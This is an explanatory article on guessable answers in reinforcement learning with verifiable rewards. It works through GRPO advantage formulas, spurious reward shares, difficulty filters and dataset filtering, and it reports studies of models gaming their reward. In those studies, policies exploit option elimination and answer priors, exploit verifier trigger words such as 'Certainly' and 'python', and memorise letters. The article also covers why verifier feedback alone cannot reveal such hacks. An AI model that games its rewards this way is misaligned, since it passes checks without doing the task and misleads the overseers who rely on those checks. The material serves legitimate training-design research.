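# Guessable answers and small answer spaces in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

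## How a checked answer can be right by chance

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on questions whose answers a computer can check. The model writes its reasoning and a final answer, a program compares the answer with a stored correct one, and training makes the responses that passed more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models, introduced the name. The method became widely known through *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model that learned to work through competition mathematics from such rewards. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe RLVR as the basis of most open reasoning models.

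A model can pass the check without solving the question. On a question with four options, a model that picks at random passes a quarter of the time, and each time it does, it earns the same reward as a model that derives the answer. Such questions make up a large share of the available training material, and developers disagree about what to do with them.

### One pass of training

Suppose the training set contains this invented question: "Positive whole numbers x and y satisfy x² − y² = 2001. What is the sum of all possible values of x?" The left side factors into (x − y)(x + y), so each way of writing 2001 as a product of two positive whole numbers gives one solution. The four products (1 × 2001, 3 × 667, 23 × 87 and 29 × 69) give x = 1001, 335, 55 and 49, which sum to 1440. The training set stores 1440 as the reference answer.

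Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses to any prompt. The policy answers the question several times, and each sampled response, including both the reasoning and the final answer, is called a rollout. DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts per question, but this example uses four. The first and third find all four factor pairs and answer 1440. The second misses 29 × 69 and answers 1391, and the fourth uses only 1 × 2001 and answers 1001. A verifier, in this case a short program, extracts the final answer from each rollout, compares it with 1440, and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek had its model put the final answer in a box to make extraction reliable. The four rollouts receive rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, in that order.

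A learning algorithm uses these rewards to update the model. A common choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO scores each rollout against the others in its group, which all answer the same question, by subtracting the group's average reward from the rollout's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

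advantage of rollout i = (reward of rollout i − group average) / group standard deviation

Here the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are 1, −1, 1, −1, as in the worked example in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026). The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in a rollout with a negative one. A clipping rule limits the size of each step, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the policy. If all the rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question on that pass.

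Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, trains a second model, often about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need the second model. *Tulu 3* used PPO with verifiable rewards, so lucky answers can be rewarded under either algorithm, although GRPO weights them in its own way.

### What the reward leaves out

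No step in this procedure checks the reasoning. DeepSeek deliberately left it unconstrained, hypothesizing that human-defined reasoning patterns might limit what the model could discover. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) define two marks for each rollout, one for whether its reasoning is accurate and complete and one for whether its final answer is correct, and set the reward equal to the answer mark.

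A correct answer to a mathematics question is only evidence of the skill that developers want to train. In board games, by contrast, the aim is to win, and the result measures that directly. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which presents the program AlphaZero, the rules of the game score the final position as a loss, a draw or a win.

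A correct answer can be strong evidence that a model solved the problem if there are many possible answers. During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right about once in a thousand tries, and luck cannot explain a rise of that size. If there were only two possible answers, a blind guess would be right half the time, and a single correct answer would be very weak evidence.

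Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, use the term spurious reward for a reward that a rollout earns with a correct answer despite flawed reasoning. Other researchers call this a false positive, which is easily confused with a verifier accepting a wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi point out that rewarding a right answer reached by flawed steps is a verifier error only if the designer intends to reward valid reasoning rather than just right answers. They report a rule-based checker that accepted no wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and rejected 10.4% of the right ones; even that checker would reward a lucky guess.

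### One question in four formats

How often a guess is right depends on the answer space, the set of final answers that are plausible given the wording of the question. Rewording the question about x² − y² = 2001 can make its answer space very large or tiny while barely changing the mathematics.

| Format | What the question asks | Correct answer | Chance of a blind hit | Spurious share of rewards |
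|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | The sum of all possible values of x | 1440 | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| Five options | The same sum, from 1001, 1336, 1391, 1440 and 2880 | 1440 | 20% | 44% |
| Yes/no | Whether the sum is greater than 1200 | Yes | 50% | 67% |
| Counting | How many pairs (x, y) satisfy the equation | 4 | about 9% | 27% |

The figure for the counting version is based on a blind guess among the whole numbers from 0 to 10. The last column is based on one rollout in five using valid reasoning and the other four guessing blindly.

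A blind hit is the simplest case of the guess rate, written g: the probability of a correct final answer when the reasoning is invalid or absent. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, use this quantity to split the pass rate, the share of rollouts on one question that the verifier marks correct. If v is the probability that the policy reaches the answer by valid reasoning, then

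pass rate = v + (1 − v) × g

With v = 0.2 and five options, the pass rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. Lucky guesses account for 0.16 of that, or 44% of passes, as the table shows. The formula assumes that valid reasoning always ends in the right answer. Guo and colleagues drop this assumption because a model can reason correctly and still fail to follow the format or instructions. Such failures lose deserved rewards but don't add spurious ones.

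The counting version lists no options, so a filter that checks only for multiple-choice questions would not remove it. Such problems are common in MATH, a standard set of competition problems with nominally open answers. Wang and colleagues sorted 7,399 of its training problems by the form of the correct answer and found that 55.95% had answers of a kind with few possible values. They put the chance of guessing an integer between −10 and 10 at 1 in 21, or 4.76%. A count cannot be negative, which roughly doubles the chance.

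A question with a small answer space can still be hard. A problem may require pages of argument even if its answer is just "yes". *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a training report, identifies complex problems with guessable answers as a source of false positives.

### Three ways to score without solving

The simplest way for an answer to be right by chance is random guessing. A random guess among k options is correct with probability 1/k, and training does not improve those odds. With five options, it is right 20% of the time at both the start and the end of training.

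A policy can improve its odds of guessing correctly by eliminating wrong options, which test writers call distractors. The distractors in the table above are fairly strong because each one results from a particular mistake. A solver who stops after one, two or three factor pairs gets 1001, 1336 or 1391, and one who forgets to halve gets 2880. If 1336, 1391 and 2880 were replaced with −12, 0 and 720½, none of the replacements could be a sum of positive whole numbers. A policy that rules them out has two candidates left and a 50% chance of guessing correctly without solving the equation. This problem predates RLVR. *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions* (2017) warned that bad distractors can make a question trivial, and gave "newspaper" and "bingo" as examples of bad distractors for a question about animals and energy.

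A model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question correctly from the options alone. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives an example in which a soda can is the only drink on a list that also includes Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model may pick the can because it is the odd one out. It may also notice that the other items do not degrade and infer that the question is about recycling, which is reasonable. A correct answer without the question therefore does not by itself prove that the model used a shortcut. The toolkit prompts models to answer from the options and then guess the missing question, and it reports a shortcut only when the answer is right and the guessed question is wrong.

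Guo and colleagues combine random choice and elimination in one expression for the guess rate on a question with n options:

g = (1 − λ) × s + λ / n

Here λ is the weight of random guessing, and s is the model's systematic preference for the correct option despite flawed reasoning. Weak distractors raise s. If half of the flawed rollouts on the weakened five-option question choose blindly and the other half eliminate the three impossible values before choosing, then g is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 35%, compared with 20% if they all chose blindly.

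The answer prior is how often each answer is correct across the training questions, and a policy can exploit it without reading any of them closely. Wang and colleagues found that a policy that always answered "2" would score 2.69% on the MATH training problems. Skewed labels can make this strategy much more effective. If 70% of the yes/no questions in a set have the answer "yes", a policy that always answers "yes" scores 70%. In the counting version of the example, a policy that has learned which counts are most common will do better than 1 in 11.

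A single rollout can combine ways of guessing, for instance by ruling out two options and then choosing the letter that is most often correct. The guess rate therefore depends on both the policy and the question, and it can rise during training if the policy gets better at elimination or at exploiting the answer prior.

### Why developers use guessable questions

RLVR training sets include multiple-choice questions largely because so many are available. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, wanted to extend RLVR beyond mathematics and code but found no large set of free-form questions with objective reference answers for general subjects. They instead used ExamQA, a set of 638,000 college-level multiple-choice questions written by experts for examinations, and removed the options before training. ExamQA covers at least 48 subjects, with basic medicine, law and economics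 among the most frequent. DeepSeek's training data for R1 included about 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and engineering, each with four to eight options, so a blind guess would be right between 12.5% and 25% of the time.

A program can check a multiple-choice answer almost without error by comparing one letter with another, but free-form answers are harder to check. In the exam questions that Su and colleagues analysed, only 60.3% of the mathematics problems had a single numerical answer that simple rules could verify, and across subjects the share was 45.4%. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers recognise 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. A language model can act as the verifier instead, but one that they cite had a false-positive rate of 33.6% on MATH-500. A developer who gives up multiple choice to avoid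 lucky guesses may therefore get a less accurate verifier, and outside mathematics it isn't clear that this is a good trade.

Keeping questions in multiple-choice format makes the reward less informative about reasoning. *Gazal-R1* (2025) describes a medical model whose GRPO training used only multiple-choice questions. Its developers concluded that the model could therefore learn to produce correct answers without mastering the clinical logic behind them.

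Developers and researchers have responded to guessable questions in four ways. Some remove them from the training set, as *Kimi k1.5* did with multiple-choice and true/false items. Others rewrite them in open form, as *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) and the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) do, so that the model has to produce the answer itself. Guo and colleagues keep the options and strengthen the distractors, so that flawed reasoning more often leads to a wrong choice. Others leave the questions as they are and change what earns the reward, or how much a correct answer counts in the update.

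Researchers disagree about whether a policy that receives spurious rewards learns to guess habitually or learns to reason anyway because valid reasoning still passes the check more often than guessing. They also disagree about which of the four treatments produces the best reasoner.

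## What a lucky answer does to the training signal

Whether lucky answers teach a policy to guess depends on how many of its rewards come from luck and on how the update uses those rewards. Researchers calculate the number of lucky rewards with the same formulas, even when they disagree about the update's effect.

### How many rewards are spurious

The pass rate is p = v + (1 − v) × g, where v is the probability of valid reasoning and g the guess rate. The second term is the part that comes from luck, so dividing it by p gives

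spurious share of rewards = (1 − v) × g / p

The table applies these formulas to a question early in training, when the policy reasons validly in 1 in 20 rollouts, and later, when it does so in half of them.

| Answer space | Guess rate | Pass rate at v = 5% | Spurious share at v = 5% | Spurious share at v = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 50% | 52.5% | 90% | 33% |
| Four options | 25% | 28.8% | 83% | 20% |
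| Ten options | 10% | 14.5% | 66% | 9% |
| A thousand equally likely answers | 0.1% | 5.1% | 2% | 0.1% |

When a question is hard for the policy, most rewards come from lucky guesses. Even with ten options instead of four, two thirds of the rewards are still spurious at v = 5%. The spurious share drops below half only when g is smaller than v / (1 − v), which at v = 5% takes at least 20 equally plausible answers.

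*STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, described this problem before the term RLVR existed. In its method, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, and the researchers fine-tune it on the reasoning that ended in the right answer, then repeat. For problems the model gets wrong, they show it the right answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. Among solutions that pass on the first try, the spurious share is the share of bad reasoning in the new training data. The paper's conclusion lists this as a limitation, saying that settings with a high level of chance performance, such as binary decisions, "yield many poor rationales" and that how to filter them was an open problem. Keeping only the solutions that pass does help a little, raising the valid share from v = 5% to about 10% on yes/no questions and about 17% on four-option questions.

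The last row of the table may be too optimistic about questions with large answer spaces, because flawed reasoning is often much more likely than a blind guess to reach the right answer. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled rollouts from three models on a mathematics training set with integer answers and had another model, Qwen3-32B, check the steps. Between 20% and 40% of the rollouts with correct answers contained flawed reasoning. If half of all rollouts have correct answers and 30% of those are flawed, the formulas imply a guess rate of about 23%, close to that of a four-option question. The comparison is loose because *FAPO* counts a rollout as flawed if any step is logically invalid, and a nearly complete solution with one slip isn't a guess in the ordinary sense.

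### Why guesses cancel out on average

A lucky guess and a valid solution to the same question earn the same reward, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. The difference lies in the misses. In a large group the average reward is close to p, so before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a passing rollout scores 1 − p and a failing one scores −p. Valid reasoning always passes in this model. Invalid reasoning passes with probability g, so its average score is g(1 − p) − (1 − g)p, which simplifies to g − p. Substituting the formula for p gives

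average advantage of valid reasoning = (1 − v)(1 − g)

average advantage of invalid reasoning = −v(1 − g)

On the four-option question with v = 5%, each lucky guess scores +0.71 and each miss scores −0.29. With three misses for every hit, guessing averages −0.04, while valid reasoning averages +0.71. The gap between the two averages is always 1 − g, which is 0.75 here and would be 1 on a question that nobody can guess. The gap shrinks as guessing gets easier but stays positive for any g below 1, which is the best argument that guessing averages out. Lucky answers weaken the signal and add noise to it, but they don't reverse it.

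Wen and colleagues prove a more general version, in which valid reasoning reaches the right answer with probability α and flawed reasoning does so with probability β. The average advantage is (1 − v)(α − β)/σ for valid reasoning and −v(α − β)/σ for flawed reasoning, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Setting α = 1 and β = g gives the formulas above, apart from the division by σ. They conclude that GRPO makes correct reasoning more likely as long as α is greater than β and the groups are large enough for stable averages. They also expect α to rise and β to fall during training. On a multiple-choice question β can fall less, because a blind guess among k options is still right 1/k of the time.

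Wang and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the same split of the pass rate by looking at what GRPO does when successes are rare. If one rollout in a group of 16 passes, dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of √15, or about 3.87. When half the group passes, each passing rollout gets an advantage of 1. Blind guessing on a four-option question produces four passes in 16 on average, so the one lucky rollout gets the larger advantage even though its group did worse than chance. Clipping doesn't prevent this, because it limits how far the policy's probabilities move, not the size of the advantage.

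Their calculation covers only the rollouts that pass. The other 15 each receive an advantage of about −0.26, for a total of −3.87. If all 16 rollouts were guesses, the update therefore neither encourages nor discourages guessing on average, but it does strongly reinforce whatever text happened to precede the lucky answer. This noise is not worst where the guess rate is highest, because a group of 16 blind guesses contains exactly one correct answer about 5% of the time with four options and about 33% of the time with ten.

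### How much slower the policy learns

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how a weakened signal affects a whole training run. It models each question as a multi-armed bandit, in which each recurring way of answering is an arm and GRPO moves probability toward the arms that score above average. The verifier accepts good responses at one rate and bad responses at another, and the first rate minus the second, J, determines the direction of learning. The policy improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. If valid reasoning always earns its reward and flawed reasoning earns it with probability g, then J = 1 − g. J is then 0.75 for four options and 0.5 for yes/no questions, both well above zero, so the policy improves in either case.

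Rad and colleagues summarise the result as "rate, not fate", meaning that with enough steps, a policy trained on noisy rewards reaches the same accuracy as one trained on clean rewards. They estimate that the policy trained on noisy rewards needs roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5.

That estimate is too low for hard questions, according to their own formula. The average advantage gap in GRPO is J/σ, and guessing changes both J and σ. With v = 5% and no guessing, passes are rare, σ is 0.22 and the gap is 4.6. On a yes/no question with the same v, about half the rollouts pass, σ rises to 0.50 and the gap falls to 1.0. The update toward valid reasoning is then 4.6 times weaker rather than twice as weak. With four options, it is 2.8 times weaker. GRPO normally gives rare successes extra weight, and guessing removes that weight by making success common. Once the policy solves almost every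 instance, the factor for yes/no questions drops to about 1.4, so guessing weakens the update most when the policy has the most to learn from these questions.

Experiments with artificial noise broadly support the prediction about direction. Rad and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python programs while flipping some of its rewards. Held-out accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. The claim about the final result has weaker support. Gupta and Joshi report from the same study that at J = 0.3 the model finished at 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. They add that a penalty for drifting from the reference model, which many GRPO runs include, makes training settle at a point that depends on J, so running longer may not close the gap.

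Tolerance also varies between models. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still climbed from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without noise. Averaged over questions, J was 0.2, lower than for any yes/no question. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4. In a third result, flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping all the rewards in up to 15% of groups lowered them by less than 2. The individual flips are closer to guessing, because lucky hits fall on single rollouts and not on whole groups.

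### When a shortcut pays better than careful work

The guess rate depends on the policy as well as the question. A policy can raise its own guess rate, and the average rewards may then favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose that on some multiple-choice questions the policy works carefully in half of its rollouts and eliminates implausible options in the other half. Careful work succeeds 20% of the time and elimination 35%. The average reward is 0.275, so careful work has an average advantage of −0.075 and elimination one of +0.075. Training therefore makes elimination more common. More rollouts or larger groups don't help, because they only make the estimate of this difference more precise.

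This is compatible with the theorem of Wen and colleagues, which classifies rollouts differently from the example. Under the theorem, a rollout is valid only if its reasoning is accurate and complete. In the example, the valid rollouts are the careful attempts that succeeded, which make up a tenth of all rollouts and always pass. The flawed class contains the failed careful attempts and the eliminations, and only about 19% of these pass. So α is 1, β is about 0.19, and the theorem's condition holds comfortably.

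The policy, though, has to choose a method before the outcome of the attempt is determined. A careful solution that succeeds and one that goes wrong halfway may open with the same words, and those words receive the average advantage of both, which is negative. To show that training preserves careful reasoning as a habit, the averaging argument needs a stronger assumption, that the methods that lead to valid reasoning pass more often than the shortcuts available to the policy on the same questions. Wen and colleagues call their own condition "logical coherence" and acknowledge exceptions, in which a bias from pretraining happens to give right answers and training reinforces it.

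Training can favor elimination at first and still end up favoring careful work. Successful careful attempts score +0.725 and failed ones −0.275, so the policy gets better at careful work for as long as it keeps trying it. If the success rate of careful work passes 35% before elimination replaces it, training starts to favor careful work. This is most likely on questions of moderate difficulty and least likely on hard questions with weak distractors.

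Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the difference between errors that a policy can learn to trigger and errors that it can't. They call an error random if it is independent of the question and the response once one knows whether the response is correct, and systematic if it depends on something in them. Their models learned to add and subtract decimals, a task on which clean training raised the reward from about 0.2 to 0.9. Random errors, at rates of 20% and 50%, mostly delayed learning. Systematic false positives did more damage:

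- When the verifier accepted answers that were merely close to the right one, nearly every rollout earned a reward by about step 50. The rewards then had almost nothing left to distinguish, and accuracy levelled off below the clean run.
- When it accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy also levelled off. The model put the word at the start and went on doing mostly correct arithmetic.
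- When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero. The model learned to write code-like text and invent its output.

The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer let through strictly fewer wrong answers than accepting them on both sides, but it led to worse results. Egashira and colleagues found that two other quantities were better predictors. The first was how often the policy already produced the trigger. The second, which they call conditional advantage, was how much better or worse than average responses containing the trigger were by the true standard. Frequent triggers led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage faded away.

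In this scheme, guessing a letter blindly resembles a random error, and elimination resembles a systematic one. The comparison is limited because the verifier in these experiments accepted wrong answers, and "Certainly" and "python" worked every time, whereas elimination only improves the odds. Gupta and Joshi note that when a trigger in the same study worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. The collapse with "python" is therefore weak evidence that elimination would cause a collapse. Their broader finding, drawn from the 58 studies in their survey, is better supported: an error's exploitability matters more than its rate.

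### When lucky answers take a growing share

A rising pass rate can hide a fall in valid reasoning. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give exact conditions for this. They assume a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct response, and they replace noisy training steps with a smooth flow that always increases the expected reward. A response that passes but fails the intended task counts as a hack. If the intended task is to reason validly, a lucky guess is a hack and the hacked share, h, is the spurious share from the first table. Valid passes then make up p(1 − h) of all rollouts, and they decline exactly when

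p × (growth of h) > (1 − h) × (growth of p)

For example, if the pass rate rises from 50% to 51% while the spurious share rises from 40% to 42%, valid passes drop from 30% to 29.6% of all rollouts. The reward curve shows only the rise in the pass rate.

Moya and colleagues attribute the growth of h to two forces. The first, hack bias, gets stronger as hacks make up a larger share of the accepted responses, because they then contribute more to the update. The second, leakage, depends on whether the change that makes valid responses more likely relative to rejected ones also makes hacks more likely relative to valid ones. Leakage can be negative, in which case it opposes the bias.

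In the simplest case, the policy can adjust the probabilities of a valid solution, an unsupported right answer and a wrong answer separately. The condition for growth then reduces to h being greater than one half. Rad and colleagues' bandit model gives a consistent result, in which training concentrates on whichever of the always-passing arms was most probable at the start. This matters for guessing because an unsupported "B" passes only sometimes across different questions, but passes every time on a question whose answer is B. At v = 5%, the spurious share is above one half for yes/no, four-option and ten-option questions, so a policy that meets the same question repeatedly may memorise the letter instead of learning the solution.

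The rest of the training set works against this. The next question may have the answer D, and an update that favours unsupported Bs will lose reward there. A real policy uses the same parameters for every question, so it can't adjust its answer to each one separately in the way the simple case assumes. The averaging argument is therefore stronger for a large, varied set that the policy sees once than for a small set that it sees many times.

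Moya and colleagues also prove that verifier feedback alone cannot reveal hacks. The record of prompts, responses and rewards would be the same whether every accepted response was good or some were hacks, so a monitor needs an outside judgement of which accepted responses are good.

### Why difficulty filters keep guessable questions

Developers usually rely on that same feedback to choose training questions. If all the rollouts on a question pass or all fail, GRPO learns nothing from it, so DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, drops such groups. The rule should remove questions that are far too hard for the policy, and on open-ended questions it mostly does. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group of G rollouts contains both passes and failures:

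probability of a mixed group = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If the policy can never solve a question, v is zero and the pass rate equals the guess rate. The table shows how often the filter keeps such a question.

| Answer space | Mixed group, 8 rollouts | Mixed group, 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Four options | 90% | 99% |
| Ten options | 57% | 81% |
| A thousand equally likely answers | 0.8% | 1.6% |

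A four-option question that the policy cannot solve thus looks moderately hard nine times out of ten. Larger groups give better averages but make the filter less likely to catch such a question. And since none of the rollouts contains valid reasoning, the update has no valid solution to reinforce. Ding and colleagues similarly remark that when a model is trained on the yes/no task of judging whether a solution contains an error, rollouts that guess the label offer little benefit.

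Rules that select the most instructive questions can do even worse. *Learning on the Job* (2025) argues that training should favour questions on which the current model succeeds half the time, because these produce the largest updates. Rad and colleagues likewise find that learning is fastest when good and bad responses are about equally likely. Their result concerns the probability of a good response, but a filter measures only the pass rate. A policy that guesses at random on a yes/no question has a pass rate of 50%, so the rule would rank an unsolvable question as ideal.

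A ceiling on the pass rate excludes some of these questions, but it helps only if it lies below the guess rate. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) chose hard mathematics problems on which Llama-3.1-8B passed at most 20% of 64 attempts and a stronger model passed exactly one of four. If Llama guessed blindly on a four-option question, the question would meet the first condition only about 16% of the time, because the expected pass rate from guessing is 25%. A ten-option question would meet it about 99% of the time.

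Guessing also distorts the training signal on questions the policy usually solves. If a policy reasons validly on a yes/no question in 80% of its rollouts and guesses in the rest, all eight rollouts in a group pass 43% of the time, compared with 17% for an open-ended version. The filter then drops the group as too easy, even though the policy still fails to reason validly in 20% of its rollouts.

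A developer who knows the guess rate can correct for it by solving the pass-rate formula for v:

v = (p − g) / (1 − g)

After correcting for blind guessing, a pass rate of 40% on a four-option question corresponds to valid reasoning in 20% of rollouts, and a pass rate of 25% to none. With groups of eight rollouts, this estimate is too noisy to be much use on a single question. Blind guessing produces three or more correct answers about 32% of the time, and three correct answers would give an estimate of 17% valid reasoning. With 64 rollouts, the standard error of the estimate is still about 7 percentage points.

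Elimination causes an error that extra rollouts can't fix. If the policy rules out two of the four options and guesses at random between the others, it passes half the time. A correction that assumes a guess rate of 25% would then estimate that a third of its rollouts used valid reasoning, when none did.

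## The case for removing guessable questions

A developer who removes guessable questions doesn't need to estimate guess rates or alter the training algorithm. The remaining questions have large answer spaces, so blind guesses earn few of the rewards.

Developers who remove guessable questions want the reward to reflect how well a model reasons. The Kimi team wanted verifiers to measure "correct reasoning rather than superficial patterns or random guess" (*Kimi k1.5*). *Big-Math* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a dataset of about 250,000 mathematics problems, objects to using multiple-choice questions in reinforcement learning because a guessed letter can earn a high reward for bad reasoning. It accepts that they may be useful in supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates a written solution.

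Strict filtering also seems to do little harm, because a good question removed by mistake is only one of hundreds of thousands. A guessable question left in the set can produce spurious rewards every time the policy is trained on it. Albalak and colleagues made their filters stricter than necessary to be sure that only suitable problems remained.

### The guess test

The Kimi team first excluded multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions. They then had a model guess the answers to general question-answering items without writing any reasoning, and removed each question for which it guessed the reference answer within eight attempts. They found that eight attempts were enough to remove most of the questions on which a model could easily earn an undeserved reward.

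If a single guess is right with probability s and the guesses are independent, then

probability of removal = 1 − (1 − s)^8

| Answer space | Chance that one guess is right | Chance of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 50% | 99.6% |
| Four options | 25% | 90% |
| Ten options | 10% | 57% |
| A count from 0 to 10 | 9% | 53% |
| A thousand equally likely answers | 0.1% | 0.8% |

A question is more likely than not to be removed once s exceeds about 8%, the chance of guessing correctly among twelve equally likely answers. A lucky guess can help an unsolvable question pass a difficulty filter, but here it counts toward removing the question, because the model had no chance to reason.

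Real guesses are less varied than the formula assumes. Suppose the guesser answers four-option questions by picking a favourite letter 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, and the favourite is right on a quarter of the questions. The test then removes nearly all the questions where the favourite is right but only 57% of the others. Overall, it removes 68% of the questions instead of the 90% the formula predicts.

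The remaining questions are also a biased sample. If a guesser answers "yes" to 90% of yes/no questions regardless of content, the test removes practically every question whose answer is "yes" but only 57% of those whose answer is "no". A policy could then score 100% on the remaining questions by always answering "no". The Kimi team avoided this problem for true/false questions by dropping them all before running the test. A milder bias can still arise among open-ended questions if the guesser favours particular numbers.

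The test also removes questions whose answers the model already knows, because success without written reasoning can come from recall as well as luck. A question about the year of a treaty has a large answer space, but if the model recalls the right year in 30% of its attempts, the test removes the question 94% of the time. At 10% recall the figure is 57%, the same as for blind guessing among ten options, so eight attempts can't distinguish recall from guessing in that case.

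Removing a question that the model always answers correctly from memory does little harm, because reasoning can add little. Removing one whose answer the model recalls only occasionally does more harm, because reasoning might have helped it find the answer reliably.

Using a weaker guesser reduces this side effect. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) adopted the Kimi test but had small models make the eight attempts. A small model knows fewer answers than a large one, but its blind guesses are right just as often. It may be worse at eliminating weak options, though, so the filter could miss some questions that the policy can guess. The paper also removed questions containing words such as "How" or "Explain" because their answers might be hard to verify. That rule would also exclude questions that begin "How many", although a program can easily check their answers.

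### Filtering by question type

To build Big-Math, Albalak and colleagues started with 643,374 problems from existing collections. They used two methods to find multiple-choice, true/false and yes/no questions, and removed every problem that either one flagged.

The first method was pattern matching. For multiple-choice questions, a program deleted strings such as the "ABCD" in "rectangle ABCD", then searched for the labels A, B, C, D or 1, 2, 3, 4 in order. For true/false questions, it searched for "true" or "false" in the answer or the last line of the solution. The yes/no rule worked similarly but also checked for wording that implies a yes/no question.

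For the second method, they wrote a prompt for each type and had the language model Llama-3.1-70B classify every problem. They inspected 100 problems the model had flagged and 100 it had not, added difficult mistakes to the prompt as examples, and repeated. They reported that after five to eight rounds, the classifier found more than 98% of the questions it was meant to find (its recall).

Together the methods matched 117,018 multiple-choice, 949 true/false and 5,375 yes/no questions. Multiple-choice questions made up 18% of the original collection and about a quarter of the 463,426 problems that remained after an earlier round of cleaning.

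The published counts cast doubt on the recall figure. The two methods agreed on about 106,000 multiple-choice problems, but the patterns flagged 5,357 yes/no problems and the classifier flagged 172, with only 154 in common. If the patterns were right, the classifier found about 3% of the yes/no questions, but if the classifier was right, the patterns removed about 5,200 problems that weren't yes/no questions. Most of the disagreement comes from one collection of olympiad problems, in which the patterns flagged 4,615 and the classifier none.

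Even for multiple choice, a sample of 100 unflagged problems is too small to establish 98% recall. If the sample contained no mistakes, the miss rate could still be up to 3%. A 3% miss rate among the roughly 354,000 problems that the classifier left unflagged would mean more than 10,000 missed questions and a recall of about 91%. Pattern matching would catch some of them. Albalak and colleagues call the filters overly strict and suggest that better ones could restore thousands of problems.

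### Guessing and the length of reasoning

Filters for multiple choice and yes/no questions miss open-ended questions with few plausible answers. Probably the broadest published list of guessable types is in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the AI company's first open-weight model. Reflection gathered more than a million mathematics and science questions and removed those that

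- ask for a yes/no or multiple-choice answer;
- contain a short list of candidate answers in their wording;
- ask for something that can take only a few values, such as the rank of a matrix;
- have a reference answer that is unusually common across the whole set, such as 0, 1 or π;
- require only a memorised definition or formula;
- accidentally reveal the answer or make it trivial.

The counting version of the x² − y² question falls under the third rule. The fifth rule covers questions that need no reasoning, even if their answer space is large. Kimi's test removes many of these questions as a side effect, while Reflection excluded them on purpose.

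Another filter at Reflection may have removed some guessable questions. It dropped questions on which a strong model did worse than a weak one, mainly because their reference answers were likely to be wrong. If both models guess blindly on a four-option question and get eight attempts each, the strong model does worse about 39% of the time.

Reflection, which removes guessable questions, argues that they can teach a model to guess within its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before its answer) instead of deriving the answer. The model then drifts towards a policy based on guessing, which hinders the growth of its reasoning. Developers want reasoning to lengthen during training because longer reasoning usually accompanies better results on hard problems.

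The argument holds only if training penalizes or limits long reasoning. Otherwise, a policy that guesses immediately would pass no more often than one that reasons at length and guesses only when it gets stuck. Training often does one or the other. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a report on another reasoning model, describes, for example, training that began with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per response and raised it in stages to 128,000.

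Suppose that long reasoning solves a four-option question 10% of the time and otherwise ends in a blind guess. It would pass in 32.5% of rollouts if every rollout finished. If 30% reach the token limit without giving an answer, the pass rate drops to about 23%, below the 25% from guessing immediately. If the question were open-ended, long reasoning with the same truncation rate would still pass 7% of the time, while an immediate guess would almost never pass.

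Rewards for brevity create the same incentive more directly. The Kimi team added a length term to the reward, which they introduced gradually because it could slow down early training:

length term for a correct answer = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

Before weighting, the length term adds 0.5 to the reward of the shortest response in a group if it is correct, and subtracts 0.5 from the longest even if it is correct. Wrong answers never gain from the term, but a short wrong answer loses nothing. A short lucky guess can therefore receive a higher reward than a long valid solution to the same question, and a short wrong guess is penalized less than a long failed attempt. Because the length term favors short guesses, the case for removing guessable questions is stronger in Kimi's training than in a run without one.

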